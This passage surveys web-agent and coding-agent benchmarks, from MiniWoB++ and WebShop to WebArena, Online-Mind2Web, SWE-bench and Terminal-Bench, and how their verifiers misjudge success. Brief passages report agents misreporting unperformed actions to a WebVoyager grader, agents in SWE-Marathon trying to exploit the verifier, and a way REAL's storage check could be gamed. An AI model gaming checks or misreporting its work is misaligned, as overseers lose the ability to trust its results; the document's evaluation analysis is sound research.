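Karpathy's web project led to *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017), which took two approaches to the problem that real websites cannot be reset. In one, crowd workers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on real websites while software recorded the web traffic. Replaying the traffic gives an approximation of the site that stays the same and does not book real flights. But the recording contains only responses to requests made during recording. If the worker searched for flights on 3 May, the recording has no response for an agent that searches for flights on 4 May.

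The other approach was to write new pages. MiniWoB, short for Mini World of Bits, had 80 small tasks, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. Each page measured 160 by 210 pixels, the same as an Atari screen. Because the researchers wrote the pages themselves, they could include a script that checked the agent's actions against the right answer. Most tasks gave a reward of +1 for success or −1 for failure at the end of the episode.

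Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, added harder tasks to MiniWoB and called the extended set MiniWoB++. Some of the new tasks took more steps, some used a synonym of the word on the page in their instructions, and some changed the layout of a form between attempts. The researchers also removed the partial credit that a few of the original tasks gave. Their agent received each page as the tree of elements, such as buttons and text boxes, that a browser builds from the page's code.

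Even on these small pages, an agent acting at random rarely earned a reward. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the average MiniWoB++ page has 28 elements and the average task takes 3.6 actions. If a task takes four steps and exactly one element is right at each, random clicking succeeds about once in 600,000 attempts. The real pages collected for *Mind2Web* average 1,135 elements, and its tasks average about seven actions, so the same calculation gives about one success in 2 × 10^21 attempts.

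Liu and colleagues used human demonstrations to narrow the search. Their program converted a demonstration of forwarding an email into a general sequence of steps: click an email title, click "Forward", type an address, click "Send". The agent then tried only actions that fitted such a sequence, and a neural network learned from the attempts that earned +1. This method succeeded 84% of the time on a task with 5 to 12 checkboxes to tick. The same network never succeeded when it first copied demonstrations and then learned by trial and error. It tended to press "Submit" too early, probably because every demonstration included that click, while the boxes to tick varied.

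The part of the program that chose the next step in the sequence did so without looking at the page. On its own, it still solved 81% of attempts at a simpler checkbox task, but only 9% when a form's layout varied. As with memorised Atari games, a fixed page let an agent do well while observing very little. (It was not completely blind, since a step could be "click the element near the word Bob".)

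MiniWoB++ stayed in use because producing a reward for each attempt takes almost no resources. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) used it to train agents with a mouse and keyboard, and *Cracking the Code of Action* (2025) still used it for experiments in reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. In the 2025 experiments, successes that took more steps earned smaller rewards.

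### WebShop: a shopping list as a formula

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was much closer to a real website. Its simulated shop had 1,181,436 products copied from Amazon and its own search engine. Crowd workers looked at individual products and wrote 12,087 instructions for finding something similar. The agent could search, open products, select options such as size and colour, and click "Buy", which ended the episode. Products never sold out, and the same search always returned the same results.

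To calculate the reward automatically, the researchers gave each product a hidden list of attributes. They extracted common two-word phrases from titles and descriptions, removed the meaningless ones by hand, and ended up with a pool of 670. The reward for buying a product is

r = t × (a + o + p) ÷ (A + O + 1)

Here A is the number of attributes in the instruction and a is how many of them the product has. O and o are the corresponding counts for options. The price term p is 1 if the product is within the price limit and 0 otherwise. The type factor t is 1 for the right kind of product and can drop to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 for the wrong kind.

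One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The hidden data lists two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole") and one option (the colour), and the price limit adds one more condition, so the denominator is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. Suppose the agent buys $80 black-and-blue sneakers that are listed as "waterproof" but not "soft sole". The reward is 1 × (1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.75. A rain jacket with the same matches and a type factor of 0.1 would earn 0.075. Any sneakers that meet every condition earn the full 1, even if they are not the pair the crowd worker was looking at, and the reward does not depend on how the agent found them.

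The partial credit was generous. A simple rule that typed the whole instruction into the search box and bought the first result averaged 45.6 points out of 100, but earned the full reward in only 9.6% of attempts. The best of the trained agents earned the full reward in about 29% of attempts, and human experts in 59.6%. When the researchers used the reward to further train an agent that had learned from human examples, its average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4, while the share of attempts earning the full reward fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. That drop is too small to mean much by itself, but the agent also visited about half as many pages and got worse at selecting options, which suggests that it had learned to buy products that only partly matched the instruction.

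The formula could also score good purchases too low, because it matched exact phrases. If an instruction asked for something "lightweight" and the product page had "easy carry", the agent got no credit for that attribute. Yao and colleagues re-scored 200 human attempts by hand, accepting synonyms. The average for ordinary workers rose only from 74.9 to 76.3, but for experts it rose from 81.5 to 89.9, so the automatic score had understated the experts' lead by about half. They concluded that the automatic score was a reasonable lower bound. But their re-scoring was a poor test for false passes, because it relaxed the matching rules and so mostly added points.

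In WebShop, the agent sees one page at a time, so it has to remember earlier products to compare them. When the researchers gave their model the previous page and its last five actions, its average score fell from 59.9 to 57.3. The history contained useful information, but this model could not use it.

Yao and colleagues also tested their agents on the real Amazon and eBay with 100 instructions. The further-trained agent succeeded on 25% of them on Amazon and 21% on eBay, not far from its result in the simulated shop. The researchers had to score every attempt by hand because the real shops had no hidden attribute lists, which the automatic score relied on. The agents searched and opened products on the live sites, but the researchers' software intercepted the final purchase, so nothing was bought.

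### Mind2Web: marking each step against a recording

Deng and colleagues wanted variety as well as real pages, so they collected 2,350 tasks on 137 popular websites. Crowd workers demonstrated each task while software saved every page. For actions that would affect other people, such as posting a comment or making an appointment, the software recorded the click without carrying it out. Many tasks therefore had no final result to check, so the researchers compared the agent's actions with the recorded ones.

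At each step, the agent receives the task, the saved page and the actions the human had taken so far. It has to choose an element and an action to perform on it, such as typing "New York" into the destination field. The step counts as correct if both match the recording, and the task counts as a success only if every step is correct.

Suppose the task is to find blue kettles in an online shop. The worker used the menus, but the agent starts with the search box, which would lead to the same kettles on the real site.

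| Step | Recorded action | Agent's action | Verdict | What the agent sees next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click "Kitchen" | Type "blue kettle" in the search box | Wrong | The kitchen page |
| 2 | Click "Kettles" | Click "Kettles" | Correct | The kettles page |
| 3 | Click "Blue" | Click "Blue" | Correct | Nothing, the recording ends |

The agent gets two of the three steps right and fails the task. It never sees its search results, because nobody saved that page. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail an agent for taking a different but valid route.

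If the agent clicks "Garden" by mistake in step 1, the verdict is the same, and the agent again starts step 2 on the kitchen page with a history saying that it clicked "Kitchen". On a live site it would be on the garden page, and a good agent would notice and go back. Mind2Web cannot test whether an agent does this, because it corrects each mistake before the next step. The recordings also contain few mistakes to learn from, because workers practised before recording and the researchers removed unnecessary steps from 187 tasks.

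The step score can therefore be too low for an agent that takes another route and too high for one that gets lost easily. False passes should be rare in the task score, because an agent must match every step the human took, but false fails could be common. The best model in the original tests got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar websites but passed only 5.2% of the tasks. Even an agent that got each step right 90% of the time would pass only about 48% of seven-step tasks if its errors were independent.

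Two actions can also be recorded differently but have the same effect on the page. For example, clicking a button may do the same thing as clicking the text inside it. Deng and colleagues wrote rules to accept such equivalents, but *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that the scoring still rejected some elements that worked identically. The paper also describes an agent that clicked on a text field before typing, as people usually do, when the expected action in Mind2Web was to type immediately.

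The harness also caused errors. Real pages were too long for the language models of the time, so a smaller model first picked the 50 most promising elements. On familiar websites, this selection left out the correct element in about 11% of steps. The larger model then had no way to choose it, even though the saved page usually contained it.

### What each design gave up

These projects showed how hard it was to combine realism, repeatability and automatic scoring. Universe ran real programs but could score only some of them, and its timing varied with the network. MiniWoB was easy to repeat and score because its pages were so simple. WebShop used real product data but had only one kind of task, in a shop with four kinds of page. Mind2Web had real pages and tests that could be repeated and scored automatically, but the pages no longer responded to the agent's actions.

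That last loss matters most for judging whether an agent can do a job. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 33 datasets, argues that researchers should compare agents by the share of tasks they complete under standard conditions. A step score is a poor substitute because an agent can get most steps right without completing any task.

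Part of the difficulty was that researchers could not check or reset the databases of websites they did not own. WebArena addressed this in 2023 by hosting its own complete, working websites. Online-Mind2Web later tested agents on live sites instead, where they could take any route but there was no recording to grade them against.

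## Working copies of websites and the live web, 2023–2026

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) chose which websites to copy and host for *WebArena* by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories and picking the four most common kinds. They set up one of each with open-source software: an online shop, a forum like Reddit, a copy of GitLab (where programmers store and review code), and the back office where a shop's staff manage products and orders. They filled these sites with data sampled from real ones, and added a map, a calculator, a notepad, a copy of English Wikipedia and some user manuals.

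WebArena's sites run in Docker containers, which package a program with everything it needs, so any laboratory can run the same copy. A script resets the sites to the same starting state. By design, the same action in the same state always has the same effect. This makes WebArena about as closed as an Atari game, though its sites are real applications.

The benchmark has 812 tasks, built from 241 fill-in-the-blank templates. One of the longer tasks is to plan a route around Pittsburgh's art museums. The agent has to find the museums on Wikipedia, locate them on the map and write the route into a file on GitLab. The agent acts as a particular user with a history on each site, so a task can be to find out when "I" last bought shampoo.

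### The tab in focus and what lies behind it

At each step, the agent receives the address of the current page, the open tabs and the content of the tab in focus. The content can be a screenshot, the page's full tree of elements, or an accessibility tree, which keeps only the relevant ones of those elements, each with its role (such as "link"), text and properties. Every element has a number, so the agent can click "Add to Cart" by giving the number 1582 instead of locating the button on the screen.

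Zhou and colleagues used the accessibility tree in their own tests. This text leaves out most of what a photograph shows, such as the pattern on a shirt. VisualWebArena, a later extension, has tasks that depend on images. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that agents in VisualWebArena observe a screenshot paired with the accessibility tree.

None of these forms of observation includes the database. The agent also can't see the content of other tabs, and experimenters can limit the observation to what fits in the browser window, so the agent has to scroll to see the rest. When the agent saves a web form, it may see a message confirming the change, but it doesn't see the record that the server wrote, which the verifier can look up.

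### Checking an answer, an address or the site itself

WebArena's scripts check one or more of three things.

| What the script checks | Example task | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's answer | Find the name and email of the customer with a given phone number | The answer contains "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" |
| The address of the page | Open the code changes that await my review | The address is that of the GitLab page listing them |
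| The content of the site | Post to ask "whether I need a car in NYC" | The latest post is in the NYC forum and contains "a car in NYC" |

Three rules determine whether an answer matches the reference. The strictest requires the two to be identical. A looser one requires the answer to contain the reference. The third uses GPT-4 to judge whether the two mean the same thing, so "2 hour 58 minutes" can match "2h58min".

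One WebArena task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations. An agent can find the answer, Samantha Jones, by filtering the orders in the back office for cancelled ones and counting them by customer. WebArena uses the strictest rule for this task. The table shows how several possible answers would score under that rule and the looser one.

| Agent's answer | Correct? | Must be identical | Must contain "Samantha Jones" |
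|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha Jones | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| The customer is Samantha Jones | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| Jones, Samantha | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Samantha Jones or Sean Miller | No | Fail | Pass |

An agent that completed the task but answered in a full sentence would therefore be wrongly marked as failing. The looser rule would fix this but would also pass an agent that couldn't decide between two names. Zhou and colleagues found GPT-4 nearly perfect at such comparisons, and it would probably judge all four answers correctly, but using it would mean the verifier is no longer a fixed rule.

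Scripts that read the site's content accept any route to the result, but they can still misjudge it. "Nobody should own a car in NYC" would pass because it contains the required phrase, although it isn't a question. "Do I need a car in New York City?" would fail because it lacks that phrase. An agent that posted the right question twice would also pass, because the script reads only the latest post.

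A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding the phone number of a shop that does not list one, and the agent should answer "N/A" or something equivalent. Judging by the published success rates, there are 36 of these. An agent that answered "N/A" to every task without opening a page would therefore score 4.4%, compared with 5.05% for the weakest model in the original tests, Google's text-bison-001.

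GPT-4 did better, completing 14.41% of the tasks. It scored 11.70% when instructed to stop if a task seemed impossible, because it then gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks. Half of their failures came from misreading the request, leaving out part of the answer or not quite finishing, for instance giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time.

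### How many successes the scripts missed

In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (October 2026), Gan, He and colleagues measured the false fails by hand. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, a selection of WebArena tasks, in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to useful menus and required fields. Reviewers then checked every failed attempt and changed a verdict only when the record showed that the agent had met the requirements. They did not accept the agent's own claim as proof.

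| Setting | Accepted by the script | Successes after review | Share of successes the script rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, with guide | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, with guide | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

The last column is the false-fail rate, assuming that every attempt the script accepted was a real success. The reviewers did not check the accepted attempts, so the audit does not measure false passes. Common causes of false fails were correct answers in the wrong format and changes to the site that the script did not recognise.

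The mistakes were uneven enough to affect comparisons. By the original scores, the agent without a guide completed six fewer tasks when the limit was raised from 15 to 25 steps. After review, the difference was one task. Someone tuning an agent on the original scores might well have concluded that longer attempts were harmful. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had also found in *AgentRewardBench* that fixed rules tend to underreport the success of web agents.

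### What WebArena Verified repaired

Researchers at the software company ServiceNow audited all 812 tasks in the original WebArena benchmark. Their revision, *WebArena Verified* (El hattami and colleagues, 2025), keeps the sites but clarifies ambiguous instructions, corrects reference answers and replaces the scripts.

The agent now has to return a small structured form instead of a sentence. The form states what the agent did (retrieved information, changed something or only navigated to a page), whether it succeeded, and what data it found. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives an example in which the agent reports monthly order counts and writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", which the software converts to full month names before comparing them. In the cancellations task, "Samantha Jones" would go into its own field, so no surrounding words could cause a mismatch.

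The form also catches some false passes. In the original, an agent asked to retrieve a figure could pass by opening the right page without reading the figure, because the script checked only the address. The agent now fails unless it reports that it retrieved something. For impossible tasks, ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* replaces "N/A" with specific codes, such as one for missing information and another for missing permission, so an agent that gives the same refusal every time scores lower.

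Some instructions had been too vague to grade. One task was to give the "full address" of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. In ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* notes, the developers quote an agent that answered with the street, town, county, state and postcode of Buffalo-Niagara airport. The repaired task requires only the name, state and postcode. Formatting was not the only problem in this example, since the repaired answer lists two airports and the agent had named one.

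In *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, ServiceNow also removed the model judge, which sometimes meant changing the task. One task originally required the agent to give the main criticisms of a product, but now requires it to list the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A script can check this list exactly, but the task no longer tests whether the agent can tell what customers were complaining about.

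WebArena Verified checks changes to a site with a script that searches the recorded traffic between the browser and the server for the right request, as ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation* explains. If the task is to change a price, the script checks that the browser sent the new price to the right address and that the server reported success. This method still works when someone redesigns the page, and researchers can regrade old attempts without running the sites. The script doesn't read the database record, but the request and the server's reply are usually good evidence of what the record contains.

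A check on requests can also end up testing how the agent did the task. One example in the documentation requires the agent to reach a product's page from the search page, so an agent that got there through a menu would fail. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) reports a related problem with Baya, a system that can call a site's programming interface directly and so change a record without producing the browser request that the script checks for. The researchers kept the clearer instructions but returned to WebArena's older checks on answers and site content, which left 581 tasks.

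There is little published evidence on how much the repairs changed scores. *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false failures for the one baseline agent its researchers tested. The effect will differ between agents, and scores on the original and repaired versions are not comparable. References to the harder subset also need a version number, because the paper describes 137 tasks and the later documentation describes 258.

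Hosted copies of websites can also become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) reports results on only 789 of the 812 repaired tasks because the other 23 needed a copy of Wikipedia that could no longer be downloaded.

### Reading business records and browser storage

Business software suits this kind of testing because much of the work ends in a record. WorkArena, which Drouin and colleagues at ServiceNow introduced in 2024, uses the company's own platform for office tasks such as filling in forms and ordering from a catalogue. Steel, a company that provides browsers for AI agents and tracks their scores, lists 33 types of task and 19,912 individual tasks on its *WorkArena* page, all graded by programs. For a task that creates a record, the program can query the platform and check the record's fields.

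*EntWorld* (Mo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) generates tasks from the databases behind six business applications, including one for managing customer relations. Its software examines the tables in each database, and a language model suggests what each table is for and how the tables connect. The software tests each suggested connection with a query and discards the connection if the query returns nothing. The model then writes a task together with the query that will check it, in SQL, the standard database language. For tasks that change data, the software tries out the change, confirms that it affects some records and then undoes it.

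This produced 1,756 tasks without anyone writing a script for each. The query can check whether the database saved an invoice, which a judge looking at the screen cannot be sure of. But a model wrote both the instruction and the query, and they may not mean the same thing, since the automatic test shows only that the query runs and returns something. GPT-4.1 completed 47.61% of the tasks, and an agent that the researchers trained for business software completed 56.89%. They estimate human performance at 85%.

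In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built imitations of 11 well-known consumer sites, including Omnizon for Amazon, Staynb for Airbnb and GoMail for Gmail. They fixed the prices, stock and date, and removed logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Everything that changes during a task is in the browser's local storage, a small store of website data on the user's computer. When the agent finishes, the verifier compares the storage before and after the attempt and checks the differences against a list of expected values. If a task involves answering a question, a model grades the answer against written criteria. Some of the 112 tasks need both checks, such as booking a place to stay and messaging the landlord about it.

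REAL also offers agents a low-level connection to the browser that lets them run their own code in the page. An agent could in principle use this to read the storage directly, or to write a booking into it without using the site to make one, and the comparison would probably still pass the result. WebArena's databases are on a server, where an agent in a browser can't edit them as easily.

When REAL appeared in 2025, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41.07% of its tasks. Its copies of websites are more predictable than the originals, but experimenters can switch on delays and errors. *WAREX* added network faults, server errors and unexpected pop-ups to existing tests, and found that success rates fell significantly on WebArena, REAL and WebVoyager, a test on live websites.

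### WebArena scores since 2023

GPT-4 scored 14.41% on *WebArena* in 2023. In October 2026, the best result on Steel's *WebArena* page was 71.6%, by OpAgent from CodeFuse AI. According to Steel, OpAgent used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to plan and review the work and a second, separately trained model to find elements on the screen.

That is close to the students' 78%, but the remaining room for improvement is hard to estimate. If the scripts rejected 15.5% to 24.6% of an agent's successes, as they did in the audit by Gan and colleagues, even an agent that completed every task would score only 75% to 85%. OpAgent may have learned to phrase its answers in the form the scripts accept, in which case its maximum score would be higher.

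WebArena scores may also come from different graders. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes an evaluation in which five copies of GPT-4.1 voted on whether an answer was correct and the agent received extra instructions for each category of site. Its results are therefore not directly comparable with those from the original grading scripts.

A high score on WebArena's few sites does not carry over to other website copies. *WebArena-Pro*, from 2026, has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted applications, and some tasks require the agent to watch video or listen to audio. The best agent used Gemini 3.1 Pro and completed 37.0% of the tasks within 50 steps.

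### WebVoyager and AssistantBench leave the laboratory

WebVoyager, which He and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests agents on 15 live websites. By early 2025 it had become the most popular live test, and developers were reporting success rates near 90%. OpenAI reported 87% for Operator, an agent that used a browser on the user's behalf.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted that agents were this good. A language model had written many of WebVoyager's tasks, using modified Mind2Web tasks as examples, and the tasks looked easy. To test this, the researchers built a deliberately simple agent that typed one query into Google, opened a result and looked for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks without ever using the website's own search or filters.

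They also found that WebVoyager's grader scored agents too highly. The grader was a model given the screenshots and the agent's final message. Agents sometimes described things in that message that had not happened, and the grader often treated these claims as true.

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) repeated the test more carefully in *Emergence WebVoyager*. They found that some tasks were ambiguous and that people ran them differently, so they set common rules for writing and running tasks. Under these rules, annotators agreed on 95.9% of verdicts, and Operator succeeded on 68.6% of tasks. It completed all the tasks on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com, so the average over 15 sites depends a good deal on which sites are included.

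AssistantBench, by Yoran and colleagues (2024), avoids the need for a judge. It asks questions whose answers should not change over time, and it scores the words that the agent's answer shares with the reference. The score is the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of the agent's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference that the agent gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

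If F1 is calculated by counting words, the answer "The customer is Samantha Jones" scores about 0.57 against the reference "Samantha Jones", with a precision of 2/5 and a recall of 1. The same answer failed outright in WebArena. Xue and colleagues call the choice of questions a reasonable compromise, but it leaves out anything that depends on current information, as well as tasks that require actions but have no answer to report.

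### Why live tasks go bad

The most obvious problem with a live test is drift, where a website changes after someone has written the task. A shop moves its filters, an airline drops a feature, or the date given for a hotel search passes. Xue and colleagues randomly sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, which was about two years old, and found that 47% could not be completed or had outdated reference steps.

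Changes to a live website can make stored answers wrong as well as break tasks. The correct answer to "What does the cheapest blue kettle cost?" can change every day, and a verifier that still uses last month's price will fail an agent that reports the new one and may pass one that quotes an old page. *Web$hell* used WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about live websites, and had to drop those whose pages had disappeared or no longer contained the answer, which left 420 questions. A verifier can also check for certain addresses or page elements along the way, as the Mind2Web-Live test did, but these change with the site too.

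Logins are another difficulty for live tests. A question such as "When did I last buy shampoo?" requires an account with a purchase history. WebArena can supply one and restore it after every attempt. On a live site, someone would have to create the account, build up a genuine purchase history and undo any changes after each agent used it. Live tests therefore tend to avoid logged-in tasks, including most email, banking and repeat shopping.

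CAPTCHAs and other bot protections stop some agents before they can start a task, so these failures don't show whether the agent could have done it. Removing sites with these protections makes the test fairer, but the score then applies only to websites that don't block agents.

On a live site, the researcher also can't look anything up in the site's database, so the grader has to rely on what the agent chose to look at. If the page goes blank after the agent clicks "Place order", the grader can't determine whether the order went through unless the agent then opened the list of past orders.

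### Online-Mind2Web, judged by people

Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, with these problems in mind. They took 167 tasks from Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, added 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for popular sites. They left out ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection. They labelled tasks by the number of steps a person needs, with 83 easy (at most five steps), 143 medium (six to ten) and 74 hard (11 or more). Their simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks, compared with 51% on WebVoyager.

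Each attempt started on the right website, and the agent was instructed not to use Google. At least two people judged every attempt from the task, the list of actions and the screenshots, and a third settled disagreements. Six agents attempted 300 tasks each, which required at least 3,600 verdicts. A model judge built for the study agreed with people about 85% of the time.

| Agent | Success rate, judged by people |
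|---|---|
| OpenAI Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

Three agents newer than SeeAct, which dated from early 2024, had not improved on it. With 300 tasks, the margin of error on Operator's score is about plus or minus 5.5 points. Operator's lead over Claude 3.7 could be due to chance, and the order of the bottom four means little, but the gap between the top two and the rest is far too large to be chance.

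These scores are also far below the developers' earlier claims. Browser Use, whose developers had reported nearly 90% on WebVoyager, scored 30% on Online-Mind2Web. Operator scored 61%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager. Harder tasks explain some of the difference, as the search agent's results suggest. But Akkil and colleagues found that Operator scored 68.6% on a cleaned-up version of WebVoyager, which is closer to 61% than to 87%. The way people ran and graded the test may therefore explain more of Operator's gap than the choice of tasks does, though this is a rough inference because the websites, and perhaps Operator too, had changed between the tests.

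On easy tasks, Operator succeeded 83.1% of the time and Claude 3.7 90.4%. More than half of Operator's errors (57.7%) involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range or missing a filter. Operator often checked its work and corrected some of these mistakes. When it succeeded, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and on difficult tasks it could take up to 44 minutes.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later tested 22 combinations of model and harness on the same benchmark. GPT-5 with the SeeAct harness scored highest, at 42.3%, for a total cost of $171. Claude Sonnet 4 completed ten more tasks with the Browser Use harness (40.0%) than with SeeAct (36.7%), but the Browser Use run cost $1,577 and the SeeAct run $246. None of the combinations matched Operator's earlier score, but this doesn't show that agents got worse, because these were different agents and the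 websites had had several more months to change.

Xue and colleagues intend to replace tasks that stop working with new ones of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores recorded a year apart will come from somewhat different tasks on somewhat different websites. A proper comparison would require rerunning the older agent on the current tasks, if its developer still offers it.

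## Code repositories graded by tests, 2023–2026

Software projects are much easier to freeze than live websites. Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, a folder where a program called Git records every past version of the files. A researcher can copy the project as it stood on a given day, let an agent work on the copy, and delete it afterwards. Many projects also come with tests, short programs that run part of the code and check the result, which researchers can use to verify an agent's work. But programmers wrote these tests to help people maintain the project, and when used to grade agents, the tests sometimes accept incorrect code and reject correct code.

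### What a repository shows and hides

An agent in a repository can usually open every file and run any command, which comes close to full observation, but there is a lot to read. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) is a benchmark built from 12 popular Python projects whose codebases average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests.

The agent cannot as easily see what the program will do when it runs. A function that formats dates may fail only on 29 February, and no output shows the failure until something calls the function with that date. The agent can run the function to check, but it has to choose 29 February as a test input.

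The agent also can't see what the project's maintainers want. Maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they know many things about the project that nobody has written down. The written request, called an issue, averages 195 words in SWE-bench. The agent normally can't see the tests that will grade its work either. It can inspect nearly the whole state of the repository, unlike in the web shop, where only the verifier could read some parts of the state, but it doesn't know exactly what counts as success.

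The harness can further limit what a model sees. In the original SWE-bench experiments, models could not open files themselves. A keyword search picked which files to put in the model's input. In almost half of the tasks, it picked none of the files that needed changing when the limit was 27,000 tokens (word fragments). Claude 2, the best model in the main test, resolved 1.96% of the issues. It resolved only 4.8% when the researchers supplied the right files, so most of its failures had other causes.

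Later harnesses let the model search, read and edit files and run programs, and their design still affects scores. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that a custom harness raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2% on a later version of the benchmark. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 33% with Brand and Denain's tools and 57.6% with the harness its developer used.

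A repository's Git history may also contain the change that the agent is supposed to write, if whoever prepared the copy did not remove later versions. For *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a model for scientific work, the developers modified one benchmark's official files so that agents could not get the answer from Git's log.

### SWE-bench, from issue to verdict

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project that its maintainers can merge into the code or reject. They kept merged requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They ran the new tests on the old code, then again after applying the rest of the change, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, and the process took very little human work.

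| Part of a task | Where it comes from | What the agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A bug report or feature request | The full text |
| Snapshot | The code just before the human fix | All of it |
| Human fix, or "gold patch" | The merged pull request | Nothing |
| Tests that must start passing | The same pull request | Nothing |
| Tests that must keep passing | Tests that pass both before and after the human fix | No list, though the snapshot already contains many of them |

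The agent submits a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The grading software applies the patch to the snapshot and runs both groups of tests. The attempt succeeds only if every test passes.

One task comes from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. A user complained that it formatted the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model trained for the benchmark found the right function, but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. The patch failed a test that produced a page with the setting off and compared it with the expected text. The human fix checked the setting first, as a neighbouring function already did. The test caught a real mistake, which the agent could have found by running Sphinx with the setting on and off.

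Tests check the outcome, so an agent can fix a bug in any way that works. But the tests may cover less than a reader would assume. In 60% of SWE-bench tasks, only one test has to start passing. A median of 51 further tests check that older features still work, but Brand and Denain note that the later version of the benchmark runs only the test files that the human fix touched. A patch can therefore break something elsewhere in the project and still pass.

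### Terminal-Bench checks the state of a machine

Terminal-Bench, released in May 2025 with 80 tasks, covers command-line work that does not end in a patch, such as configuring a network, recovering a file or training a small model. Each task has a written instruction, a Docker container to work in, a human-verified solution, and tests that examine the container when the agent is done. The developers also supplied a simple agent, Terminus, whose only tool is a terminal window to which it sends keystrokes.

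In one task, the agent has to fit two peaks in a Raman spectrum, a measurement of how a material scatters light. Such data normally comes in wavenumbers, but this file uses wavelengths. Terminus looked for the peaks as if the file used wavenumbers and got impossible results, including negative peak heights. It said it was checking the results but didn't notice the problem. Everything it needed was on the screen, so the failure was in its reasoning.

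Version 2.0 of the benchmark had 89 tasks, and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) calls it the standard test for agents in terminals. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of the 89. Nine tasks depended on something on the internet that had changed since their release, so a container does not keep a task fixed if it has a network connection. Eight gave too little time, memory or other resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In other tasks, the instructions did not match the tests. One asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests were written for Spark SQL, which uses a different dialect, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. After the repairs, the same agent, Claude Code with the Opus 4.6 model, scored 12.1% higher.

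The developers have since dropped the idea of a final version of the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because solutions had become public. Its version numbers show how each update affects old results. Agents must attempt the tasks again after a move from 4.0 to 5.0, existing attempts only need regrading after a move from 4.0 to 4.1, and scores remain valid after a move from 4.0.0 to 4.0.1.

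Agents with a command line can also attack the verifier. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very long tasks, with attempts averaging 27 million tokens. The best agents solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. Reviewers looked for ways to cheat the tests before release, but agents still tried to exploit the environment or the verifier in 13.8% of attempts. Cheating is a bigger problem when the tests also supply the reward for training.

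### Tests that reject good fixes

Some SWE-bench tasks were known to have vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers per task, and removed those with these faults. The remaining 500 became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then used widely to advertise new models.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up only six points in six months. The slowdown could have meant that models were reaching the limit of their ability or that the remaining tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

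The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and required code details that a correct fix did not need. In 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things not in the description. The other seven had various faults.

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test can reject a correct fix. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show type hints, which pyreverse ignored. Type hints are notes in Python code that indicate, for example, that a variable holds text. The human-written fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The issue does not mention this name, but the test file imports the function by name, so any fix without a function of that name fails.

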